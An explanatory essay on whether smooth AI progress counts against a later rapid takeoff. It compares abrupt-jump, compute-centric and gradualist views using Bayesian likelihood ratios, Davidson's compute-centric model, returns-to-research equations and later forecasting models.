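# Does smooth AI progress count against a later rapid takeoff? What compute-centric models predict and what would test them

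## What do the rival views say, and when does evidence tell them apart?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from partly automating human cognitive work to doing all of it, and then beyond. Researchers disagree about how long it will last and how much warning people will get, which affects how to prepare. If AI passes through many intermediate stages, developers can test systems a little weaker than human experts and learn from what goes wrong, and governments have time to act. Scott Alexander's essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) argues that if AI skips those stages, safety methods must be ready in advance, because nobody will have had a chance to try them out.

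Writers define takeoff as starting and ending at different points. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, measures it from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. He admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary, but a single success such as automated driving could meet a 5% threshold, and at 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) used the term for a later period, from human-level AI to AI far above it. Davidson's best guesses were about three years for his period and less than a year for Bostrom's, so people who expect the same AI progress can still quote very different takeoff times.

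### Smoothness and speed

Progress is smooth if it comes without sudden jumps, but it can still be extremely fast. Alexander compares this to Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous at the scale of a millimetre but too steep to ski safely.

The older terms "slow" and "fast" takeoff blur the difference between how quickly AI progresses and whether it jumps. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a widely adopted test: takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Output now takes roughly 25 years to double. The test mostly measures speed, though it sounds like a test for jumps.

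Christiano did part of this arithmetic himself, in a reply to a post called *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*. If AI can stand in perfectly for human workers, total output is human output plus AI output. If human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81, so the total had already nearly doubled, from about 1.01 to 2, and ordinary growth in human output would cover the shortfall. This takeoff just about counts as slow. If AI output grows tenfold every year instead, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is only 1/8, and the total has risen by only about an eighth over the previous four years. This takeoff counts as fast, even though AI output grows exponentially with no jump.

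Christiano's own beliefs changed in a similar way. In that reply, he raised his probability of a fast takeoff, as defined by his own test, from 30% to between 40% and 50%. He put nearly all of that probability on scenarios close to the test's boundary, and his probability of a sudden leap from nowhere had fallen below 10%.

### Three views

On the abrupt-jump view, a single insight or threshold takes AI from weak to superhuman, with few useful steps in between. Its best-known defender is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He claims that even if some underlying curve looks continuous in hindsight, nobody will know beforehand where on that curve the world-changing abilities will appear.

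On the compute-centric view, capability rises continuously with effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. AI also speeds up AI research, a little at first and later a great deal, so progress looks steady until AI can do most of the research, then becomes very fast. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a plain-language companion to Davidson's report, discusses whether human-level AI will be "a bolt from the blue" or will arrive many years after AI that is nearly as capable.

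Gradualists think progress is just as steady now, and that automating AI research will not set off a self-sustaining acceleration. Their reasons vary, and include that new ideas get harder to find and that experiments need computing power, which more or smarter researchers cannot supply.

| View | Before AI automates AI research | After AI automates AI research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abrupt-jump | A mixture of steady trends and surprises, with no reliable sign of the threshold | Superhuman AI very soon; the jump may well come first and bring the automation with it |
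| Compute-centric | Steady improvement, with a slowly growing contribution from AI to the research | Steep acceleration, still without a jump |
| Gradualist | Steady improvement, with a modest contribution from AI to the research | More steady improvement; any burst of speed fades |

The compute-centric and gradualist views make almost the same predictions in the middle column and very different ones in the last. As of 2026, we are still in the period the middle column describes, and all the evidence so far comes from that period.

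### What makes an observation informative

Bayes' rule gives the exact sense in which an observation can favour one view over another. In its odds form the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how much more probable you think hypothesis A is than hypothesis B before you look. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if A is true, divided by its probability if B is true. Written out for an observation E:

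P(A | E) / P(B | E) = (P(A) / P(B)) × (P(E | A) / P(E | B))

Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives an example. Either Andrew or Betty is picking you up from the airport, and you think they are equally likely, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. You see a blue car, which Andrew is twice as likely to drive. The car honks, which is four times as likely if Betty is driving, and it got there before you, which is twice as likely if she is. If the three clues are independent, the odds for Betty are 1/2 × 4 × 2, or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%. The calculation uses only the ratios, so it doesn't matter how often either of them honks in absolute terms.

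An observation can be true and fit a hypothesis perfectly without supporting it against a given rival. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) uses the word "diagnosticity" for the power of evidence to separate hypotheses. In its example, a doctor can infer from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but the temperature hardly helps to identify the illness. Suppose that nine in ten people with influenza run a fever, as do nine in ten people with a bacterial chest infection and one in a hundred healthy people. A fever then favours influenza over good health by 90 to 1. The ratio between influenza and chest infection is 1 to 1, so a doctor who was undecided between them should remain just as undecided after taking the temperature.

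So the same reading is strong evidence on one question and no evidence on another, and how diagnostic it is depends on which two hypotheses you compare. For this reason, Heuer advised analysts not to list everything that agrees with their favourite hypothesis, as they naturally do, but to take one item of evidence at a time and ask how probable it would be under each hypothesis. He noted that people who do this often find their judgement rests on very few items.

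Smooth AI progress does little to separate the three views. The abrupt-jump view allows for both trends and surprises, so a run of steady years is somewhat less probable on that view than on the compute-centric and gradualist views, and each such year should count slightly against it. (Christiano tried to quantify this in 2023.) The likelihood ratio between the compute-centric and gradualist views is close to 1, because both predict steady years with about the same confidence. It may not be exactly 1, since compute-centric models include a research speed-up that grows before full automation. This makes the two forecasts diverge, slowly at first.

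The entry *Inductive Logic* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors, and we should read a decade of smooth AI progress the same way. The probability that Yudkowsky's abrupt-jump view loses goes to the gradualist view and the compute-centric view, which predicts a coming explosion, in proportion to the probability each already had. Smooth progress therefore favors both views over Yudkowsky's but does little to distinguish between them.

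### How the dispute arose

The debate over takeoff speed is older than the compute-centric models. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on a blog. Hanson expected an AI revolution to unfold over decades, as the Industrial Revolution did, while Yudkowsky thought the main change could take anywhere from a few hours to a few years. In 2018 Christiano argued for gradual change, though far faster than Hanson expected. He reasoned that before anybody builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that would already change the world almost as much.

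Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their debate over Christiano's essay, is still the fullest statement of the abrupt-jump objection. Yudkowsky denied that having most of a technology gives you most of its effect. He estimated that chimpanzees share at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but have far less than 10% of the human impact on the world. His other example was that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its traffic.

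Christiano's essay had already argued that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science or building technology, so a small change could release a great deal of unused ability, whereas AI companies constantly select for usefulness and will pick up such gains as they appear. Yudkowsky replied that, whatever evolution was selecting for, the human case still proves that small design changes with enormous returns exist. He seems right, but the human case does not show that thousands of people searching for such changes will find the important one late and all at once, as an abrupt jump would require.

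Christiano and Yudkowsky got stuck when they tried to turn this into forecasts. Yudkowsky kept claiming that events had borne him out, so Christiano asked him to name something he expected to see beforehand. Yudkowsky answered that his more confident claims were about what happens after AI has passed the human range, and that he expected world output to stay on trend right up to the end. Alexander wrote in summary that both men predict steady growth and that "these worlds look the same until you are dead." They could hardly find an observation that one view made much more likely than the other did.

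Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found a question on which their forecasts differed. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano recorded that he gave an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 a probability of 8%, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. A medal would therefore favour Yudkowsky by a factor of at least two. In 2025 experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. But a factor of two is a weak test of their theories, because their forecasts also depended on how hard Olympiad problems are for a machine. The research group Epoch AI went further, arguing in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the medal revealed little about progress in capabilities at all, since the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve.

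Davidson's January 2023 report was the first compute-centric model of takeoff. It replaced arguments by analogy with equations for research effort, computing power and automation. It did not refute Yudkowsky, because Davidson assumed that capabilities improve continuously with research effort. He listed this assumption as a limitation and allowed for jumps only by adjusting his final estimates by eye. The report shifted attention from whether progress would be smooth to what smooth progress would lead to once AI took over the research.

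Yudkowsky made an argument in 2021 that bears directly on that question, although he aimed it at Christiano. Christiano had written that AI that improves itself only tolerably well will arrive before AI that does so brilliantly. Yudkowsky pointed to the neutron multiplication factor in a nuclear pile, which is the number of new neutrons each neutron produces. At 0.999 the chain reaction dies out, and at 1.001, which is only 0.2% higher, it grows without limit. After ten thousand generations, the number of neutrons has fallen to less than 1/20,000 of its starting value in the first pile and grown about 22,000-fold in the second. Yet somebody who watched the factor rise gradually from 0.9 to 1.001 would see a smooth curve.

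Alexander doubted that the comparison works for AI, because he could find no equivalent of losing neutrons. He thought any system that keeps improving itself is "critical" in some sense. He instead imagined Elon Musk swapping his brain for an equally capable computer that he can edit, and finding, after a year of work, a change that makes him slightly cleverer. The next change might take longer because he has already used up the easiest one, or less time because he is now better at looking. Progress keeps speeding up without outside help if his added ability outweighs the added difficulty every time, but if the difficulty wins, each gain takes longer than the last.

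In 2021 Christiano expected AI research as a whole to speed up. Some system would double its pace, the next doubling would take perhaps six months, and the one after that perhaps three. A gradualist expects the time between doublings to stay long or lengthen. But while people still do most of the research, its pace depends mainly on how many researchers there are and how much computing power they can buy. The compute-centric and gradualist views explain this equally well, so they agree about the past. What evidence could tell them apart before AI takes over AI research?

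## Why do compute-centric models predict steady progress first and fast progress later?

Compute-centric models use the same equations before and after AI takes over AI research, but the source of research labour changes. While people do the research, the equations give steady progress. As AI systems take over the work, improving them also increases research labour, so progress can keep speeding up, but only if improvements don't get harder to find too quickly.

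### Effective compute and the gap to cross

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built the Full Takeoff Model around the effective compute that goes into the largest AI training run. He split it into three factors:

effective compute = software × hardware × spending

Spending is the money spent on computing for the training run, hardware is the number of calculations each dollar buys, and software is the efficiency of the algorithms. If researchers learn to train an equally good system with half the calculations, software has doubled, which in the model has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Because the model multiplies these factors, their growth rates add.

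The model also requires an estimate of how much effective compute has to increase during takeoff. Davidson's best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, training AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks would take about 10^32 calculations, and training AI that can do all of them would take about 10^36. By these estimates, developers need about 10,000 times as much effective compute at the end of takeoff as at the start.

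He acknowledged that his evidence for this number was thin. The training run for GPT-3 was about 300 times as large as the one for GPT-2, and he guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or 90,000-fold in total, which is nearly five orders of magnitude. Comparing human brains suggests a smaller gap. People with 10% bigger brains score about 5 IQ points higher on average, so a brain ten times as big might be worth 120 points, though he called this extrapolation heroic. That suggests one or two orders of magnitude. But if AI can learn a fifth of all tasks from short exercises and needs training on month-long projects for the rest, the gap could be more than five. He settled on four and thought anything from one to eight was plausible.

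### From eight years to three

Davidson first worked out how long it would take to cross the gap of four orders of magnitude in effective compute if AI did none of the research. In this toy version, companies initially raise the effective compute of the largest run by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Part of that growth comes from devoting a rising share of the world's AI chips to a single run. That cannot go on for long, and when it stops, growth slows to about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. The average is roughly 0.5 a year, so the crossing takes about eight years.

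The full model treats human investment more carefully than the toy version and includes delays and bottlenecks that the toy version ignores. These changes alone lengthen takeoff to about 12 years, and including AI's own contribution shortens it to about 5. At each time step, the model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, uses this to estimate the share of tasks AI can do, and adds AI's work to people's work in software research, chip research and the rest of the economy. Software, hardware and spending then grow a little faster, so the next training run is bigger than it would have been and AI can do more tasks.

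A Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model many times with randomly drawn parameters, gave a median takeoff time of about three years. Takeoff took less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. The median is below five years partly because the simulation discarded draws in which AI could already have automated a noticeable part of the economy in 2023, which ruled out many of the wide gaps. The simulation also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work, so that AI is already speeding up its own development when takeoff begins.

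The difficulty of building AI that can do everything affected the result more than any other parameter. When Davidson lowered the median training requirement from 10^36 to about 10^31 calculations, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years. A lower requirement leaves less room for a wide gap. It also means developers are using only a small share of the world's chips when takeoff starts, so they can scale up quickly by using more.

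### Why the early years look ordinary

Davidson also reported how fast software, hardware and world output would be growing at various times before AI could do all cognitive tasks. The table gives each one's median doubling time in years.

| Years before full automation | Software | Calculations per dollar | World output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
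| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

In Davidson's model, software progress speeds up by only about 20% between ten and five years before the end, as its doubling time falls from 2.9 to 2.4 years. Its pace doubles over the next three years, then becomes six times faster in a single year. An observer five years before the end would see smooth progress with a slight acceleration, and would struggle to prove the acceleration was real. Most measurements of software progress that Davidson had in 2023 gave doubling times of between one and two years, depending on the domain, and he chose 2.5 years as a cautious figure. The change from 2.9 to 2.4 years is much smaller than that disagreement.

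World output does change visibly at five years, but those figures are the least reliable in the table. The model leaves out the time businesses take to adopt new technology, which is why Davidson thought its economic growth rates were far too high.

The slow start follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that AI research consists of many tasks, that progress needs all of them in fixed proportions, and that AI has taken over a share f of them and does them fast enough never to hold up the rest. The people who used to do those tasks move to the remaining ones, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − f) times as much human effort as before, and research goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

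| Automation share | Research speed-up, 1/(1 − f) | Ceiling if AI does unlimited work on its tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.17 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| 40% | 1.67 | 4.6 |
| 80% | 5 | 125 |
| 95% | 20 | 8,000 |

If the automation share rises from zero by five percentage points every year, then after four years research goes 25% faster than it would without AI, and after eight years 67% faster. In the nineteenth year the share goes from 90% to 95%, which doubles the speed-up from 10 times to 20 times. The share rises steadily throughout, but the speed-up grows by more each year because each step removes a larger fraction of the work that people still have to do.

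The last column drops the assumption that tasks come in fixed proportions. Having AI do a huge amount of the work it has automated can partly make up for a shortage of the work it can't do. For example, a lab with too few people to design good experiments might run many mediocre ones instead. Under Davidson's guess at how far this substitution can go, the maximum speed-up is the cube of what the simple formula gives. This maximum assumes unlimited AI labour and leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

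*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives early-phase estimates close to those from the simple formula. They are guesses about the speed-up when AI could automate 20% of tasks in the wider economy. If AI had also automated 20% of AI research by then, the paper's guess is a speed-up of about 1.3, compared with 1.25 from the formula. If it had automated 40% of AI research, the guess is about 1.8, compared with 1.67. The paper gives a 15% chance to an effect smaller than 1.3 and a 30% chance to one larger than 1.8.

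Overall progress speeds up even less than this, because software is only one of the three factors. In the toy calculation, it supplies about a third of the growth in effective compute. If AI made software research 25% faster and did nothing else, effective compute would grow only about 8% faster. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so a one-off speed-up gradually loses its effect on the pace of progress.

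### What happens when AI does all the research

For the period after full automation, most models use an equation that economists developed to study innovation. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give it in this form:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is the rate at which it improves. E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ describes what happens when more researchers work at the same time. If they get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1, and doubling the workforce less than doubles the rate of improvement. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as software gets better. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software:

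growth rate = E^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as A rises. To keep software growing at a steady rate, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, which means that:

growth rate of software = (λ/β) × growth rate of research labour

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. While people do the research, r only determines how much software progress a company gets from a given amount of hiring. Davidson, for example, fitted a value of about 1.25 to past data, using research spending in place of labour, so he expected software to grow by 31% a year if cumulative spending grew by 25%. A lower r with faster hiring would give the same smooth curve. So you can't infer r from steady software progress unless you also know how fast research effort was growing.

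Full automation makes r much more important. Suppose first that better software simply lets each chip run more AI researchers. Software that is twice as efficient then gives you twice as many researchers, so E is proportional to A. If better software instead makes each AI researcher more able, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers again rises in proportion to A, though they admit that this is questionable. Replacing E with a constant times A gives:

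dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now depends on A alone. If λ is greater than β, so that r is above 1, every improvement in software raises the growth rate, and progress accelerates even without more people or chips. If r is 1, the growth rate stays constant. If r is below 1, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Compute-centric models don't all put r above 1, and they come closest to the gradualist view on this question.

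Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates from three fields of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. They start from an estimate that software improvements currently double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months, which is far faster than Davidson assumed in 2023. The second doubling then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, the fourth 2.0, and the ninth about two weeks. Progress is ten times as fast as today after 8.5 doublings, and nine doublings take about 17 months.

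The pace after full automation depends heavily on r. If λ − β were −0.39 instead of 0.39, each doubling would take 1.31 times as long as the one before, and the same nine doublings would take more than 12 years. Both cases start with a 4.5-month doubling, so nobody could tell them apart from the pace of progress on the day of full automation.

The λ of 1.40 in this example looks odd. It means that doubling the research workforce more than doubles progress, but λ is usually included because extra researchers get in each other's way. Other versions of the equation cap it at 1. Progress still speeds up very quickly if you set λ to 1 and lower β to 0.72, which keeps r the same. Each doubling then takes 82% as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times faster after about 23 months instead of 17. But if you set λ to 1 and leave β at 1.01, r falls just below 1 and progress no longer accelerates.

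The example may understate the starting pace, because it assumes that software progress on the first day of full automation is no faster than it is now. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer already has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers, if expert-level AI needs about as much computing power as today's systems. Companies now employ thousands. For this reason, Davidson expected the first doubling after full automation to take a month or less. If it took one month and each later doubling again took 76% as long as the one before, nine doublings would take less than four months.

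The equation also leaves out two things that could slow progress, the computing power that experiments need and the data that training needs. And r must eventually fall below 1 as software nears the physical limits of what a chip can do. Chan and colleagues therefore claim only that progress would accelerate while r stayed above 1 and no other bottleneck appeared.

### Coding, research taste and the wider economy

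The equation above treats research labour as one thing. The AI Futures Model, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues released in December 2025, separates coding from research taste. Taste here means the skill of choosing research directions, picking the right experiments and learning from the results. The model goes through three stages:

1. AI automates coding. The forecasters extrapolate the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, and adjust for AI's help with research and for slower growth in compute and staff. The stage ends with an Automated Coder, AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it.
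2. AI acquires research taste. The stage ends when AI has as much taste as the best human researcher and can do all the research without people.
3. AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence. The forecasters define this as being further above the best humans than the best humans are above a typical professional, by a factor of two, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Taste gets its own stage because faster coding eventually stops helping. Faster programmers can set up more experiments, but a company has limited compute to run them. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so it can keep speeding up progress when compute is short. Whether the final stage accelerates therefore depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than good ideas become scarce (r is a similar comparison of λ with β). With Lifland's median parameters, it doesn't accelerate, and if only taste were improving,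 each doubling of the research speed-up would take about 20% longer than the one before. Doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations.

The model still often produces a fast takeoff, because the company's computing power also keeps growing. With Lifland's parameters, AI goes from Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year in 26% of simulations and within three years in 43%. His own overall estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip manufacturing and the rest of the economy. This period differs from the one Davidson measured because it starts later, with the complete automation of coding, and continues past human level.

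The same group's earlier model, which was behind the scenario *AI 2027*, contained a mistake that shows why the early speed-up matters so much to these forecasts. The model implied that if AI doubled the speed of research, software progress would be twice as fast permanently. This ignores β, since faster research also reaches the harder ideas sooner. Correcting the mistake and lowering the estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it automates coding made the forecast date of full coding automation about two years later. Other changes brought the total delay to between three and five years.

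New evidence has since moved the forecasts earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier still. These updates change when the coding stage is expected to end, but don't by themselves show what will happen after it.

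GATE, a model that Epoch AI published in 2025, keeps Davidson's basic structure but puts more weight on the wider economy. AI takes over more tasks as effective compute grows, and the economic effects feed back into AI progress. With GATE's median parameters, AI can do all cognitive tasks in 2034. GATE also assumes slightly less substitution between tasks than Davidson did. At 80% automation, this halves the ceiling on the speed-up from 125 to about 62, which suggests how loosely the evidence constrains the right-hand column of the table above. Neither model is meant to describe the period after full automation in detail.

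### Can progress accelerate without full automation?

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that the share of AI research automated by AI follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, approaching 100% but never reaching it. Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, wanted a model that was easier to understand than the AI Futures Model, so he used 8 parameters instead of 33. His model uses the simple 1/(1 − f) speed-up, where f is the automated share. He assumed that this share was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which implies a speed-up of between 1.33 and 2.

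Kwa's median simulation passes 99% automation in 2032, and research output rises between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035 in most simulations. Yet software never grows faster than exponentially, so this compute-centric model has nearly complete automation without self-sustaining acceleration. Software efficiency rises between 1,000-fold and 10-million-fold by 2035 in most simulations, and it would rise 2-million-fold if today's pace of about fivefold a year continued for nine years. The extra research output therefore seems mostly to maintain the present pace as ideas get harder to find.

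*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows that progress can accelerate even without full automation. In this model, AI improves in two ways. It becomes capable of a larger share of research tasks, and it becomes more efficient, so that the same chips do more work on tasks it can already do. Progress accelerates without more people or chips only if both happen quickly enough. If capability lags, the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress. If efficiency lags, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and the total AI workforce doesn't grow.

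The condition on capability is simple when tasks can't substitute for each other at all, as Kwa assumed. If a 1% improvement in software shrinks the human-only share of tasks by μ%, acceleration requires λ × μ to exceed β. In Kwa's ranges, λ (which he calls alpha) is at most 0.35 and μ is at most about 0.67, so λ × μ is at most about 0.23, while β is at least 0.3. His simulations therefore could not have accelerated by themselves, whatever values he drew. He chose these assumptions to be conservative, so his result isn't evidence that acceleration won't happen.

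When Tadepalli fitted the model to recent data, both conditions held in 49% of random draws from a range of published inputs. According to the paper, this share is not the probability that acceleration will happen. At the central estimates, capability was well above its threshold. Efficiency, which plays much the same role as r in the simpler equation, was 1.07, barely above its threshold. The model also leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which could stop an acceleration even if both conditions held.

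### How long does one round of improvement take?

If r stays above 1, the equation for full automation implies that software quality becomes infinite in a finite time. In the worked example, the doubling times of 4.5, 3.4, 2.6 months and so on never add up to more than about 19 months, however many doublings you include, so the curve becomes vertical at that point. Nobody expects this literally, but some forecasters think progress could follow such a curve for a long stretch before something stops it.

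Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this is harder to get than the equation suggests, because the equation treats the feedback as instantaneous. In practice, AI has to design an improvement, test it and often train a new system before the improvement can help with the next one. Ord calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time. He compares the feedback to the howl when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. The howl seems to rise continuously, but if the two are 30 metres apart, it rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them.

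Growth can look very different when improvements come in steps. If a system's capability starts at 2 and grows at a yearly rate equal to its square, it reaches infinity after six months with instantaneous feedback. If the system instead improves once a year, adding the square of its current capability each time, it reaches 6 after one year, 42 after two and 1,806 after three. That growth is still faster than exponential, but capability is finite at every date because only finitely many improvements have happened by then.

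For a vertical line, the generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite period. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum grows without limit. If each is half the last, the sum is finite. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that AI would take over making chips faster. If the first doubling of chip speed took two years, AI running on the faster chips would need only one year for the next, then six months, and infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. When generation times shrink fast enough, the size of each improvement hardly matters, as long as the total improvement has no upper limit.

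Ord uses r for a different quantity, the whole exponent in dA/dt = k × A^r, which equals 1 + λ − β. With r as the returns to research effort used here, λ/β, his exponent is 1 + β(r − 1). The numbers from Chan and colleagues give 1 + 1.01 × 0.386, or 1.39, which matches λ/β only because β happens to be close to 1. With β = 0.5 and returns of 2, Ord's exponent would be 1.5. The two quantities are easy to confuse because, for both, progress switches from fading to accelerating at 1.

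His objection applies to the 17-month example. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more, but the third doubling of software quality has to happen in only 2.6 months. To keep to that schedule, developers would have to get more than one doubling out of each training run, or find improvements that don't need a new run. Chan and colleagues mention that developers could keep improving a model after its main training or make training itself more efficient, but they don't know how far either can go.

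Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. He describes a possible alternative in which human researchers drive exponential growth at first. As AI does more of the work, generation times shorten and the growth rate climbs, which looks like an explosion. When generation times can't get any shorter, growth settles into a new, much faster exponential, then later levels off as software approaches some limit. A takeoff like this could still be very fast. Ord points out that if AI only made research ten times faster, and the gains never compounded, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

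## What would a purely gradualist view predict instead?

People who expect no self-sustaining acceleration give different reasons. Some think AI research will run short of inputs such as ideas, computing power or people who can do the few tasks that AI can't. Others think research may well speed up while the rest of the economy still changes slowly. Each reason implies a different point at which events would start to depart from the compute-centric forecast. Several of the best-known sceptics nevertheless expect explosive growth eventually.

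### Ideas get harder to find

If ideas get harder to find quickly enough, r is below 1 and progress slows once AI does all the research. From the New World's *Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing* argues that every research field in history has reached diminishing returns, so the probability of runaway self-improvement must be far below 0.01%. It adds that scientists built microscopes and particle accelerators that helped them do more science, and companies reinvest their profits, but none of this led to runaway growth.

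The history doesn't show that r is below 1. Compute-centric models assume that ideas get harder to find, and they can still produce an acceleration. Better AI software creates more AI researchers, unlike a better microscope, which doesn't create more biologists. r measures whether it creates enough of them to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt a software explosion on other grounds, write in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that one would be about as likely as not if research effort were the only input.

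Forecasts with a low r and a high r differ clearly only once AI does all the research. When AI does 20%, 50% or 95% of it, research is 1.25, 2 or 20 times as fast under the simple formula, whatever r is. Each boost fades sooner if r is low, but the rising share of research done by AI hides the fading until that share reaches 100%.

Even then, "below 1" covers very different futures. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator*, from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates how much automation speeds up software progress when there is no software explosion but computing power keeps growing. A simple version needs only a little algebra. Suppose the number of AI researchers is proportional to the number of chips times the efficiency of the software, and ignore the computing power that experiments need. Software then settles at a steady pace:

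growth rate of software = r / (1 − r) × growth rate of computing power

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. If that continued and r were 0.5, software would also improve 3.3-fold a year, roughly its recent pace. If r were 0.6, it would improve sixfold a year, and if r were 0.8, more than a hundredfold. None of these rates is self-sustaining, because progress would slow if the supply of chips stopped growing. But a gradualist who expects progress to continue at its present pace has to assume that r is about 0.5 or less, or that the growth in chips will slow.

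The best compute-centric reply is that r for software alone is the wrong test, because research fields can push each other along. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by the same four economists and forecasters, shows how. Suppose software research and chip research both have returns of 0.6, so neither could accelerate by itself. A 10% increase in research effort in both fields makes software and chips each about 6% better. The same money then buys about 12% more AI labour, which is more than the 10% increase in effort. The paper adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of work in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. That simulation leaves out the bottlenecks that most gradualists care about.

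### Experiments need computing power

Erdil and Barnett think research needs data from experiments as well as thought, and experiments need chips. As a guide to how well thought and experimental data can replace each other, they use an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which puts the elasticity of substitution, sigma, at 0.7. At that value, they write, a software-only explosion would fizzle out before software became ten times as efficient.

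Suppose research labour and computing power start with equal weight, sigma is 0.7, and computing power stays fixed. Automating 20%, 50% and 95% of the labour multiplies effective labour by 1.25, 2 and 20, as before. But research as a whole becomes only 1.1, 1.4 and 2.8 times as fast, and no amount of labour can make it more than about 5 times as fast. This forecast is therefore lower than one that ignores compute, even well before full automation, though telling 1.4 from 2 in a real company would be hard. After full automation, progress would follow the supply of chips.

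The evidence for such a low sigma in AI research is thin, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Erdil and Barnett point out that, among the software fields they compare, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental computing power and the fastest progress, each at three- to fourfold a year. They add that programmers have automated much of their own work for decades without any explosion. This second point is weak evidence here, because compute-centric models also predict only a modest speed-up from partial automation.

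AI Futures Project's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* replies with a thought experiment. NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company. SlowCorp has the same total computing power but a fiftieth of the working time, a fifth of the staff and weaker researchers. If computing power were the main limit on progress, SlowCorp should do almost as well. The essay guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total progress in a tenth of its time or less. It then imagines AutomatedCorp, which has fifty times NormalCorp's working time, fifty times its workforce and only world-class researchers, and suggests that the jump from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp resembles the jump from SlowCorp to NormalCorp.

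However, the intuition about SlowCorp is compatible with a sigma of 0.7. In the worked example above, cutting research labour to a fiftieth makes research about 15 times slower, whereas multiplying it by fifty makes research only 3.4 times faster. The thought experiment is therefore evidence against the claim that labour hardly matters, but weaker evidence about how much extra labour would speed up research. Today's companies would have to sit just where the gains from extra labour start to run out, which could seem like a coincidence but might result from how they choose to divide their budgets between staff and chips.

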